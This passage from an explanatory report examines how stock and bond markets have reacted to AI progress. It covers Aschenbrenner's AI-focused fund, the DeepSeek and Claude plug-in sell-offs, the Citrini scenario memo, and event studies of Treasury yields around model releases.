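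The essay is the best evidence that he had valuable information, because he published specific forecasts in it before he had a fund to promote. Buying shares in makers of fuel cells and memory chips also required some idea of what the industry would run short of, not just general enthusiasm for AI. The fund bought shares in Anthropic in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion, and they had risen almost fifteenfold by the time it went public. That gain also depended partly on access, since Anthropic was still private when the fund invested.

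Sceptics give more weight to luck. Fortune (2025) reported that some people, including several of Aschenbrenner's former OpenAI colleagues, saw him as a "lucky novice with no finance track record". Almost all of his positions depended on companies continuing to spend more on AI, so six good months of returns are closer to one successful bet than to twenty. According to Huxiu, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuing companies, criticised Aschenbrenner for letting conviction make his positions too large, but did not object to the bet on AI itself.

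The Free Press accused Aschenbrenner of going "full Kelly". The Kelly rule tells an investor how much to bet to make money grow as fast as possible in the long run. For shares, the amount is

f = μ / σ²

where f is the size of the position as a multiple of the investor's money, μ is the expected yearly return above that of safe assets, and σ is the volatility. If an investor expects AI shares to beat safe assets by 40% a year, with a volatility of 50%, the rule gives 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, or $160 of shares for every $100.

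Even if both estimates are right, an investor who follows this rule has a one-in-three chance of losing two thirds of the starting money at some point. If the true return is 20% instead of 40%, the same position grows no faster in the long run than cash, so an investor can be right that AI shares will do very well and still gain nothing by overestimating how well. Whether or not Aschenbrenner used the rule, a loss the size of his in July is normal for an investor who follows it.

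His profits are also weak evidence for his views on transformative AI, because they came from a boom in data centres. Only the bet against bonds depends on explosive growth, and it has not made money.

### Who copied him?

Many people followed the fund's trades. Stephen Witt wrote in the *New Yorker* (quoted by Prajan) that buying data-centre suppliers and betting against vulnerable software companies had become known in finance as the "Leopold trade". ForkLog's *Aschenbrenner's picks and shovels* describes thousands of traders tracking the fund. When its 13F had not appeared by the deadline in May 2026, some speculated that the fund had asked regulators to keep its positions secret. It filed the next working day. Insider Monkey's *From Fired Researcher to $13.7 Billion King* describes a stock-picking newsletter that selected shares directly from the filing.

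An investor can buy Bloom Energy because Aschenbrenner's fund owns it, or because its price has risen, without having any opinion on AGI. Such buyers resemble the trend-followers in Hong and Stein's model, and they see the fund's holdings up to four and a half months late.

At its peak the fund was large enough to matter to the smaller companies it owned, and imitators added to its influence. But it was small compared with the largest markets. Its $45 billion was little more than 1% of Nvidia's market value of about $3.4 trillion in December 2026, about 0.2% of the US government's tradable debt, and about 0.01% of the world's household wealth. If wealth determines each investor's influence on bond yields, the 30-year real rate would have risen by less than 0.1 basis points even if all the fund's clients had expected transformative AI by 2032.

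### What he thinks investors still miss

In a 167-page letter dated 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner told his investors to expect superintelligence in 2028. He thinks 2027 alone will bring roughly as much progress as three ordinary years, because AI now does much of the work of improving AI. By the end of 2027, he expects leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined total of more than $1 trillion a year.

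He says professional investors expect Anthropic's yearly revenue to reach only $120–200 billion by then, which he equates to 0.3 to 0.6 years of normal AI progress. If he is right, investors have priced in at most a fifth of the coming progress. This assumes that revenue will keep rising with AI ability as it has so far. He also concedes a problem with the forecast of three years: AI researchers can now write 50 times as much code, but scarce computing power may limit them to about twice as many experiments.

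The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter as an example of how far Silicon Valley's views have diverged from Wall Street's. In 2024, Aschenbrenner could plausibly explain that gap by saying few people had heard the argument. After two years of publicity and one of the largest trading losses in history, it is more likely that many professional investors have heard it and disagree.

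Aschenbrenner has one of the shortest timelines of any prominent investor, yet he predicts in the letter that Nvidia will lose much of its value, because AI will be able to design chips and rewrite the software that ties customers to the company. He thinks more than 400 of the S&P 500 companies may end up with limited value. He still expects real interest rates to rise, which would hurt bonds and property. He thinks gold may become less scarce once people can mine asteroids, but he would be happy to own the *Mona Lisa* for the long term.

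## Two sudden sell-offs after public AI news

Aschenbrenner thought that only a few hundred people understood what was coming. One way to test whether investors lag behind is to measure how long prices took to react to AI news with a clear publication date. Two sell-offs allow such a test. In January 2025, chip shares fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap AI model, and in February 2026, shares in software and data companies fell after Anthropic released tools for office work. Investors could have read the news days or weeks before each sell-off.

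Such a delay has at least three possible explanations, each implying a different price pattern. If the news spreads slowly, prices should drift as more investors hear it. If many traders already know but are waiting for others to care, prices should jump when publicity peaks. In both cases, the change should last. If investors overreact, prices should recover.

A trader may have good reason to wait before betting against an overpriced share, because the bet earns far less per year if other investors take years to agree that the share is overpriced. A sign that everyone is now reading the same news is therefore useful to the trader, even if the news is old.

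### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, released a model called V3 on 26 December 2024 and reported that training it had cost $5.576 million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives estimates of about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and test runs, and analysts later questioned the company's claims.

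On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that it had trained to reason through problems step by step. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in maths and science, and cost about one twenty-seventh as much to use as o1's preview version. Anyone could download R1's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it on their own computers.

The dates of the app ranking and the search peak below come from Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*.

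| Date | Event | Time before the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3 and its training cost | 32 days |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 and its prices | 7 days |
| 26 January | DeepSeek passes ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store | 1 day |
| 27 January | Nvidia falls by 17% | – |
| 28 January | US Google searches for DeepSeek peak | 1 day after |

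Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value on 27 January, more than any other company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which sell or run data-centre equipment, each fell by at least 8.7%, NBC DFW reported. The S&P 500 fell by only 1.5%. Meta rose by 1.9% and Amazon by 0.2%, which makes sense if investors expected big chip buyers to need fewer chips.

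Investors said they had learned that AI might need far less computing power than they had assumed. If a small Chinese company could train a leading model for a few million dollars, forecasts of chip sales were too high. But the training cost had been public for a month. According to Gizchina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek’s Rise*, DeepSeek had also said in December that training took only two months.

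R1 did add something important by showing that such a cheap model could compete with o1. That was public from 20 January, a US market holiday, so investors had four full trading days to react before shares fell. The main new fact over the weekend before the fall was how many people had downloaded the app.

Confino (2025) reported in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* that Wall Street quickly called the reaction "overdone". Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day, recovering roughly two fifths of the loss, and were above their old price by the summer. Its revenue for February to April rose from $44 billion in 2025 to $82 billion in 2026. Cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, weekly use rose about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026, according to Taboga.

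This shows that investors' fears did not come true, but the fears may still have been reasonable. If investors thought there was a one-in-three chance that cheap training would halve Nvidia's future profits, a 17% fall was about right. The quick rebound is better evidence of overreaction, since little could have happened overnight to remove the risk, but it reversed less than half of the fall.

### Who gained from DeepSeek

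Zhao used an event study to test whether cheap, downloadable AI made its likely users more valuable. Zhao counted how often American companies mentioned generative AI in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls and split the companies into two groups at the median, testing AI developers and their hardware suppliers separately. Zhao then added up each company's abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January, adjusting for market-wide movements and for differences between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

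The companies that talked more about generative AI gained about 1.2% relative to the others. That gain was worth roughly $200 billion across 733 companies, about a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. Developers and hardware suppliers lost 4.6%.

The gain did not reverse. The likely users of AI kept outperforming for up to a month, as expected if investors were still working out who benefited. Traders buying whatever had just risen could produce the same pattern for a while, as in Hong and Stein's model. But Zhao also found that these companies later talked more about adopting open models and that analysts raised their forecasts for them, so the gain probably wasn't only due to traders chasing rising prices.

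Like many studies of a single event, the test has the weakness that the returns of 733 companies over the same six days are not independent observations. Other events that week could have moved many of them together. For example, Donald Trump became president on the day R1 was released. To check for this, Zhao sorted companies by how often they mentioned tariffs or the presidential election, and found no similar effect. There was also no effect in the six days before the release.

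Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked 17 communities on the social network Bluesky, from AI researchers to marine biologists. DeepSeek's release produced the highest peak in discussion of any AI event between January 2025 and August 2026, and the communities began discussing it at nearly the same time. Bluesky users are not a sample of investors, but these communities seem to have noticed the news more or less together. Their peaks should have been further apart if the news had spread slowly from specialists to one group of outsiders after another.

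### Software companies in February 2026

Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, on 12 January 2026. Within a week it was pushing down software shares, according to Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026). On Friday 30 January Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for particular kinds of work, including one that could review contracts. The specialist website Artificial Lawyer covered Anthropic's legal tools on Monday morning, and share prices fell on Tuesday 3 February.

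The losses below come from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

| Company | Main business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database, news | Nearly 18% |
| RELX | Legal and scientific databases | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and tax information | About 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
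| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 9% |

The delay was four days from the release and one day from the specialist coverage. It may have been even shorter, because Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, dates the announcement of the legal plug-in to 2 February. (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent by subscription.)

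Much of the decline came before Tuesday, however. Thomson Reuters' shares lost 22% in 2025, and after Tuesday's fall they were down 33% for 2026. An investor with $100 of the shares at the start of 2025 had about $64 before Tuesday's fall and $52 after it, so three quarters of the loss came before anyone blamed the legal plug-in. Some of that earlier loss surely had causes other than AI, but Reuters reported that parts of the sector had been under pressure for some time because AI could do the work these companies sell.

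Lenders may have noticed even earlier. According to WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork's Debut* (2026), David Carruthers of the research firm Credit Benchmark said that credit risk at software companies began to rise in 2023 and that credit markets were pricing in the danger nearly two years before shareholders. This is weak evidence, because interest rates had risen steeply by 2023, which alone would have made indebted software companies riskier.

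Thomson Reuters lost almost a fifth of its value after Anthropic unveiled a contract-reviewing plug-in, a fall that may seem absurdly large. Legal products bring in only about half of the company's revenue, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, and the plug-in threatened its software for organising legal work more than its database. If the legal business made up half of the company's value, it would have had to lose 36% of its own value to account for the whole fall.

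But the value of such companies depends mostly on distant profits. Under the formula used above for Nvidia, a company whose profits grow by 5% a year for ever, and whose investors want a 9% return, is worth 1/(0.09 − 0.05), or 25 times next year's profit. If expected growth drops to 4.1%, it is worth 20.4 times, or 18% less. Thomson Reuters's shares could therefore fall that much if investors expected its profits to grow about one percentage point a year more slowly, even if they did not believe that Anthropic would ruin it.

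Financial-service shares fell in a second wave of selling on Thursday 5 February, when Anthropic released an updated model that could analyse company accounts and regulatory filings (Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026)). Between 28 January and 10 February, the S&P 500's software and services companies lost roughly $1 trillion in market value, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026). That period begins two days before the plug-ins came out, so they cannot have caused the whole loss.

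### The Citrini memo

On Sunday 22 February the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo from June 2028. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, AI agents replace programmers, financial advisers and middle managers. Their employers spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more people, and nothing stops the cycle. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls by 38%.

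In the memo, the damage also spreads to the financial system. People who lose well-paid jobs stop paying their mortgages, which are part of a $13 trillion market. Software companies such as Zendesk default on billions of dollars of loans because their customers build their own software with AI. Output keeps growing, but the income goes to the owners of computing power and not to ordinary consumers, which Citrini called "Ghost GDP".

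On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index fell by 821 points. IBM lost nearly 13%, the investment firm KKR 9% and the delivery company DoorDash 6.6%, according to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which blamed Citrini's memo. About 16 million people read the memo on X. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, said he would not have published it for free if he had known it could move the market (GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026)).

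It is hard to say how much of the fall the memo caused. DePorre (2026) called it the primary reason, while Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called it partly responsible. According to TheStreet Pro, most of the financial press spent the day blaming Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs. IBM had a separate problem because CNBC reported that day on Anthropic's tools for modernising COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. IBM earns money from maintaining COBOL systems.

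In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) tested the COBOL explanation with an event study of 31 companies. Eight, including IBM, maintain or modernise old software, and 16 are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on it. From 23 to 25 February, the maintenance companies lost 6.4% and the financial companies 2.6% relative to the other seven, which are software and cloud companies.

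Gong dates the event to 24 February, but the maintenance companies lost only 0.9% over 24 and 25 February. Nearly all of their loss came on the 23rd, when investors were reading about COBOL, tariffs and the memo at once. Cheaper modernisation should have helped banks and insurers by lowering their costs, but their shares fell too. That fits the memo's warning about mortgages, or the tariff news, better than it fits the COBOL news. The study cannot separate these causes because it covers so few companies and there was so much other news.

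Anthropic had been promoting this use of its tools since 2025. So IBM's shares, like Nvidia's a year earlier, fell after new publicity about something specialists could already have known.

### The economists' replies

On 24 February, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). Flight pointed out that advertised jobs for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he also argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, even if the technology itself improves very fast. He added that replacing office workers would require far more computing power, which would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.

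Flight mainly objected to the memo's economics. If AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, the savings become lower prices or higher profits, and someone spends or invests them. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40, and AI moves $20 from the workers to the owners. Total spending stays at $100 as long as the owners spend or invest the extra $20. If they leave half of it idle, spending falls by $10, which would be a very deep recession. Citrini's story therefore works only if owners get much richer and neither spend nor invest most of the gain. That is hard to reconcile with the memo's description of companies buying more and more computing power.

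The economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong were also critical. Armstrong later thought a milder version could be right, after the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky wrote to him about the "Engels' pause". This was a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when output per person in Britain rose while wages stagnated. A repeat would be bad for workers even if demand did not collapse.

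The job figures are less reassuring than Flight's 11% suggests. By October 2026 the index of software job postings was 16% higher than in January 2025 but about two thirds below its February 2022 level, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). Most of the decline came before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot be the main cause. Citrini was wrong to say these jobs were already collapsing, but a recovery from such a low level is weak evidence that they are safe.

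### How much did software shares recover?

In the week of the memo, software shares rose when Anthropic announced partnerships with companies including Thomson Reuters, FactSet and Salesforce. Shares in those three companies were still far below their prices at the start of the year (Fintool, 2026).

The S&P software and services index lost about 25% between 12 January and 23 February. It fell again when Anthropic unveiled its Claude Mythos model that spring, and was then down 25.5% for the year (Market Traders Daily, 2026, *AI Disruption Jitters Return*). It had therefore made almost no lasting recovery after several weeks. In July the software and outsourcing companies that Aschenbrenner was betting against rose by 30 to 50%. A share that has lost 25% must rise 33% to regain its old price, so some of these companies' shares may have recovered completely. But part of the rise probably came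 from his fund buying back the shares it had borrowed.

Software companies' customers had not obviously stopped buying. Ready-made software rose from 46.3% of American companies' software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share they built themselves fell slightly. But 32% of respondents to a survey cited in *The Customer Is the Builder* said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because its own staff could build the equivalent with AI. The investment figures end before Claude Cowork existed, so they are weak evidence about whether investors overreacted to it.

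### Slow news, shared attention or overreaction?

Shared attention best explains the date of the DeepSeek sell-off. Slowly spreading news could explain why nothing happened in December, but it would predict several smaller falls as more investors heard, and chip shares fell mostly in one day. That day came straight after DeepSeek's app reached the top of the charts. Traders learned a great deal from the ranking about what everyone else would be reading, though almost nothing new about training costs. EntreMed's shares followed the same pattern in 1998, when they jumped after a newspaper article about old results. Overreaction seems to have deepened the DeepSeek sell-off.

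Slow diffusion explains more about the software sell-off. Thomson Reuters' shares declined for over a year as AI improved, and the plug-ins sped up the decline. Investors had to work out which products AI could replace, and that is much harder than reading a number in a technical report. Mike Archibald, a fund manager, told Reuters that "the market just shoots first and asks questions later", and he may have been right about that Tuesday. But if the whole fall was a mistake, investors with a lot of money at stake took months to correct it.

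The memo is the clearest case of shared attention because it was fiction and contained no new facts, but its analysis could still have been useful. Many investors had thought about AI replacing programmers, but fewer had traced the effects to mortgages and private loans, and KKR invests heavily in private lending. Working out what public facts imply takes effort, as Grossman and Stiglitz argued, so investors can learn from a good argument even when all its facts were already public.

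Investors may also be reacting faster. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another model close to the best in the world, on 16 July 2026. Taboga found that prices moved almost immediately, whereas they took a week to react to R1. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% in both sell-offs, but Nvidia lost only 4.6% in the second, while the Chinese AI developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax lost 35.1% and 17.1%, respectively. Kimi K3 was bad news mainly for its direct competitors because it was not especially cheap to run. The comparison is rough, because chip shares were already falling that week and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

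Well-known sell-offs make price changes seem more sudden than they are. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measured how closely companies' share prices moved with the growth of AI use on OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. The fifth of companies whose prices moved most closely with that growth outperformed the bottom fifth by 0.60% a week. Around major model releases, the gap was 1.7% over five days. In weeks without such releases, it was still 0.34% a week, more than half the figure for all weeks.

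Investors therefore seem to revise their views of AI steadily as well as in jumps. These shares may instead have higher returns because they are riskier. It is difficult to tell which explanation is right from just over two years of data during a boom.

### Profits or transformative AI?

Shares of Nvidia, the AI industry's main supplier, had their worst day in almost five years in the DeepSeek sell-off because investors were worried about the company's profits. If they had been thinking about transformative AI, the news should have made them expect it sooner, because a company that can train a good model for $6 million could train a much better one for $600 million. For this reason, Aschenbrenner's forecast attributed half of all AI progress to better algorithms.

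The plug-in sell-off was also about which companies would keep their customers. On 3 February the S&P 500 fell by only 0.84%, while shares in legal publishers fell by 13 to 18%. If investors had concluded that AI would soon transform the whole economy, they would have had reason to reprice nearly everything, including bonds. Nvidia's shares fell by 2.8% that day, although a company that sells AI chips should benefit when software companies lose business to AI.

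Citrini's memo came closer, because it described AI doing most office work within about two years. But its figures of 10.2% unemployment and a 38% fall in share prices are roughly what the United States experienced in 2008 and 2009. The memo describes a severe recession with falling prices, in which safe bonds would probably do well. That is almost the opposite of the explosive growth and high interest rates in Chow and colleagues' argument. Flight compared AI to the steam engine and the internet, neither of which raised growth to near 30% a year.

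## Bond yields around 30 AI model releases

In both sell-offs, shares fell mainly because investors worried about particular companies' profits. Government bond yields should better reflect what investors expect for the whole economy, because the payments on US Treasury bonds don't depend on any one company's profits. Andrews and Farboodi measured how bond yields moved around the dates of 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

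Yields fell. At some maturities the average fall was more than ten basis points, and yields were still lower about six weeks after the release. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 3%. Andrews had thought that "maybe we'd find growth expectations rising", according to MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, and he called the fall very surprising. (The article also says that bond prices fell, which is the wrong way round.)

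Andrews and Farboodi define transformative AI as any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, including AI that ends human life. AI that led to growth of 4% a year for decades might qualify, so their results are only loosely relevant to the tenfold increase in growth that Chow and colleagues had in mind.

### How the study works

A safe bond's payments are fixed, so its price changes only when investors change how they value future money. They should do so if their beliefs about growth or extinction change. Andrews and Farboodi used the Federal Reserve's daily estimates of yields on single-payment bonds, with maturities of 1 to 30 years for ordinary Treasury bonds and 2 to 20 years for TIPS.

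They chose the four developers from the rankings on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Each developer had a model in the top five in more than 40% of the sampled rankings. One of the 30 dates is in 2022, six are in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025.

The study measured yields from 15 trading days (three weeks) before each release to 15 trading days after, or from 30 before to 30 after. The windows start early because some people see a model before the public does. The evaluation group METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. A longer window captures more leaks, but also more news unrelated to AI.

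With so many releases, the windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, yet the whole period has only about 800, so an average day belongs to more than two windows. A simple average would count the same movement in yields several times. Andrews and Farboodi instead used a regression that splits each day's movement among the releases nearby:

Δy(t) = α(t − τ₁) + α(t − τ₂) + … + ε(t)

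Δy(t) is the change in a yield on day t, the τs are the release dates whose windows include that day, and ε is everything else. For example, 25 February 2025 was one trading day after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. If yields typically fall by one basis point the day after a release and by two basis points two days before one, the two releases together should lower yields by three basis points that day. Adding up the αs over the whole window gives the total change around a typical release.

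This works properly only if every release has the same effect and the effects are additive. Andrews and Farboodi concede that it is imperfect, since GPT-4 was presumably bigger news than Grok 4.1, but they think ignoring the overlap would be worse.

### Could chance explain the fall?

Bond yields move a lot for other reasons, so they could have fallen around the 30 releases by chance. Andrews and Farboodi checked for this possibility in two ways.

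The permutation test runs the same regression 5,000 times, each time on a new set of random trading days with as many in each year as there were real releases. The p-value is the share of these runs in which the random dates produced a change at least as extreme as the real one. A p-value of 0.04 means that random dates would do this about 4% of the time.

The weakness of this test is that real releases are not scattered at random, because developers may hurry to respond to each other's releases. The time-shift test keeps the real dates and moves the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, so that each release lines up with yields from the wrong time. If the fall is just as large with the wrong yields, it had nothing to do with the releases. The time-shift test assumes that the bond market behaved in much the same way throughout. It also needs 199 trading days of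 data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the latest eight dates, leaving 22.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested 12 yields, seven from ordinary Treasuries and five from TIPS. If the 12 were unrelated, and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 46% chance of at least one. Yields of similar maturities move together, so the true chance is lower, but still above 5%. To correct for this, they compared the most extreme change among all the yields with the most extreme change in each set of random dates or shifted yields. The corrected p-values are below, including those for two groups of releases they also tested separately.

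| Releases | Test | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts of AI nearer | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that brought forecasts of AI nearer | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

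Across all 30 releases, the fall in yields is significant at the usual 5% level only in the 15-day window tested with random dates. With shifted yields, the 15-day result is significant at the 10% level, and the 30-day result isn't significant at either level. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for testing two windows gives 0.078 with random dates and 0.16 with shifted yields, so the 30 releases are only suggestive evidence. The claim that the fall lasts six weeks depends on the 30-day window, where the evidence is weaker.

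### Good news and bad news about progress

Some releases disappoint people, so averaging all 30 may mix good news about AI progress with bad. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question, with more than 1,900 participants, on when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They counted a release as good news about the speed of progress if the median forecast moved to an earlier date in the 15 trading days on either side of it. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13.

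Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases but did not move unusually around the other 13. The fall is significant at the 5% level in both windows when tested against random dates, but only in the shorter window when tested against shifted yields.

The second group is small enough that a real effect could go unnoticed, so finding a clear result only in the first group does not prove that the groups differ. A better test is to rank all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and again by how far yields moved, then compare the rankings. In the 15-day window they agree quite well. The correlation for ten-year TIPS is 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the corrected p-value for all the yields is 0.003. In the 30-day window the relationship is not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.441.

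The evidence is probably weaker than the figure of 0.003 suggests. The test treats the 30 releases as separate observations, but xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day. Their windows overlap except for one day at each end, so the changes in yields and forecasts are nearly the same for both releases, and the test counts any agreement between yields and forecasts twice. Several other pairs of releases are one or two trading days apart.

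It is also odd that yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 and 1.3 points around the other 17. By that measure, the 13 were also good news, but less so. However, forecasters had put the probability above 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from a handful of early releases.

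### Why the direction is a puzzle

In Chow and colleagues' formula, interest rates rise when people expect transformative AI sooner, because they then expect either to be richer or to die. Yields should therefore have risen most around the releases that brought the forecast date nearer, but they fell around those releases.

To put numbers on this, Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the same formula for forward rates, which are the rates that today's bond prices imply for a period starting in the future. For lending that starts ten years from now and ends in year h, the rate is roughly

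f = ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²(h − 10)σ²

Here ρ is impatience and γ is aversion to unequal consumption, as before. The term μ is the growth that AI is expected to add, σ² is the uncertainty about that growth, and δ is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money. Both outcomes have the same effect on a bond because they make its payment worthless.

The formula can be used to test whether uncertainty explains the fall. If nobody knows whether AI will add one percentage point or five to growth, the gap between the possible outcomes widens every year, so a rise in uncertainty should lower distant rates more than near ones. But Andrews and Farboodi found that rates beyond year ten fell by about the same amount at every horizon, 0.098 percentage points per release.

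That leaves μ and δ. With γ = 2, investors would have had to lower their forecast of yearly growth (μ) by 0.049 points at each release. If growth forecasts stayed the same, they would have had to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (δ) by 0.098 points.

Neither explanation is believable when added up over 30 releases. The first implies that expected yearly growth fell by 1.47 points, but Chow and colleagues assumed growth of only 1.8% a year without transformative AI. The second implies that investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance fell by 2.9 points. They would have had to put that chance at 2.9% or more in November 2022, which is about 45% over 20 years. Even if the risk started only after ten years, it would have added about two points to the 30-year real rate, which was 1.6% in total at the end of 2022.

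The total change in yields may not equal the sum of these falls, because other AI news between releases may have pushed yields up. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

The paper also found that the price of ordinary Treasuries rose relative to TIPS at maturities of nine years and more. If investors had only become less worried about extinction, both kinds of bond would have gained by the same percentage, since extinction makes both worthless. Investors seem to have also lowered their long-term inflation forecasts, although the evidence for this is only marginally significant at the shorter of these maturities.

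### Ways good news could lower yields

Several economists have tried to explain how yields could fall while investors become more hopeful about AI. One possibility is that the rich save more. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes an economy where AI takes over work and the income goes to the owners of capital, who like being wealthy for its own sake. In the long run the interest rate is

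R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value having it. If impatience is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If the owners' wealth doubles, the rate drops to 1.3%, because they want to save so much that borrowers can pay them less.

This explains lower rates once AI has made the owners rich, but in the July 2026 revision of the paper, rates rise before then because companies borrow heavily to build the machines. In Caballero's original January version, the required return fell as the boom went on. The revision fits the bond data badly. A bond's yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates investors expect over its life, so under the revision, good AI news should raise the yields of short bonds and lower only those of long ones. Around the 17 good-news releases, TIPS yields fell most at the shortest maturities, which start at two years.

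Another possibility is that AI makes the government's debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets, while much of government spending depends on how many people are old or ill. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, they calculate that if growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would raise revenue by more than spending, which would benefit bondholders.

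They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would make the government's $32 trillion of debt worth $1.3 trillion more, even after allowing for the higher interest rates that growth brings. They say yields would fall by 70 basis points in one passage and 101 in another. On either figure, about 0.01 percentage points of extra annual growth would be enough to lower yields by ten basis points, and 0.3 to 0.4 points would be enough for thirty such falls. This is a far more plausible change in investors' beliefs than the ones above, and it is in the expected direction.

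The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries than they used to and sell them on bad news about the budget. If so, good news about the budget should raise their prices. But Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the price of insurance against a US government default. That insurance doesn't cover inflation, which is an easier way for a government to reduce the real value of what it owes. TIPS do protect against inflation, and their yields fell too, which suggests that lower inflation risk doesn't fully explain the drop in yields.

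Corporate bond yields are harder for the theory to explain. Tax revenue doesn't back corporate bonds, so if the government alone had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened. It widened around the disappointing releases but not around the good-news ones. Safer public finances may make companies safer too, but to explain the good-news result, the effect on corporate yields would have to be almost exactly as large as the effect on Treasury yields.

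The windfall may also never reach bondholders. Kung and colleagues point out that Congress spent the surpluses of the late 1990s on tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. A working paper by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve found that AI could reduce the US deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that disruption from AI could cancel more than half of that (reported in Bove 2026).

The remaining explanation is that the gains from AI go to shareholders while buyers of safe bonds expect to lose out, as in Maresca's second model. This fits the fall in corporate yields, since worried savers also buy highly rated corporate bonds. Farboodi described two explanations of this kind to MIT Sloan, one about lost jobs and one about gains for entrepreneurs, but said she and Andrews had no specific evidence for either.

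### Open-weight models

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the analysis with a different set of models. Nearly all the releases Andrews and Farboodi studied were of closed models, whose weights only the developer has. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, from developers including Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

| Releases from late 2022 to 2025 | Number | Change in the 30-year Treasury yield after 15 trading days |
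|---|---|---|
| Closed | 24 | Fell by 13–18 basis points |
| Open-weight | 23 | Rose by 11–15 basis points |
| All | 47 | Close to zero |

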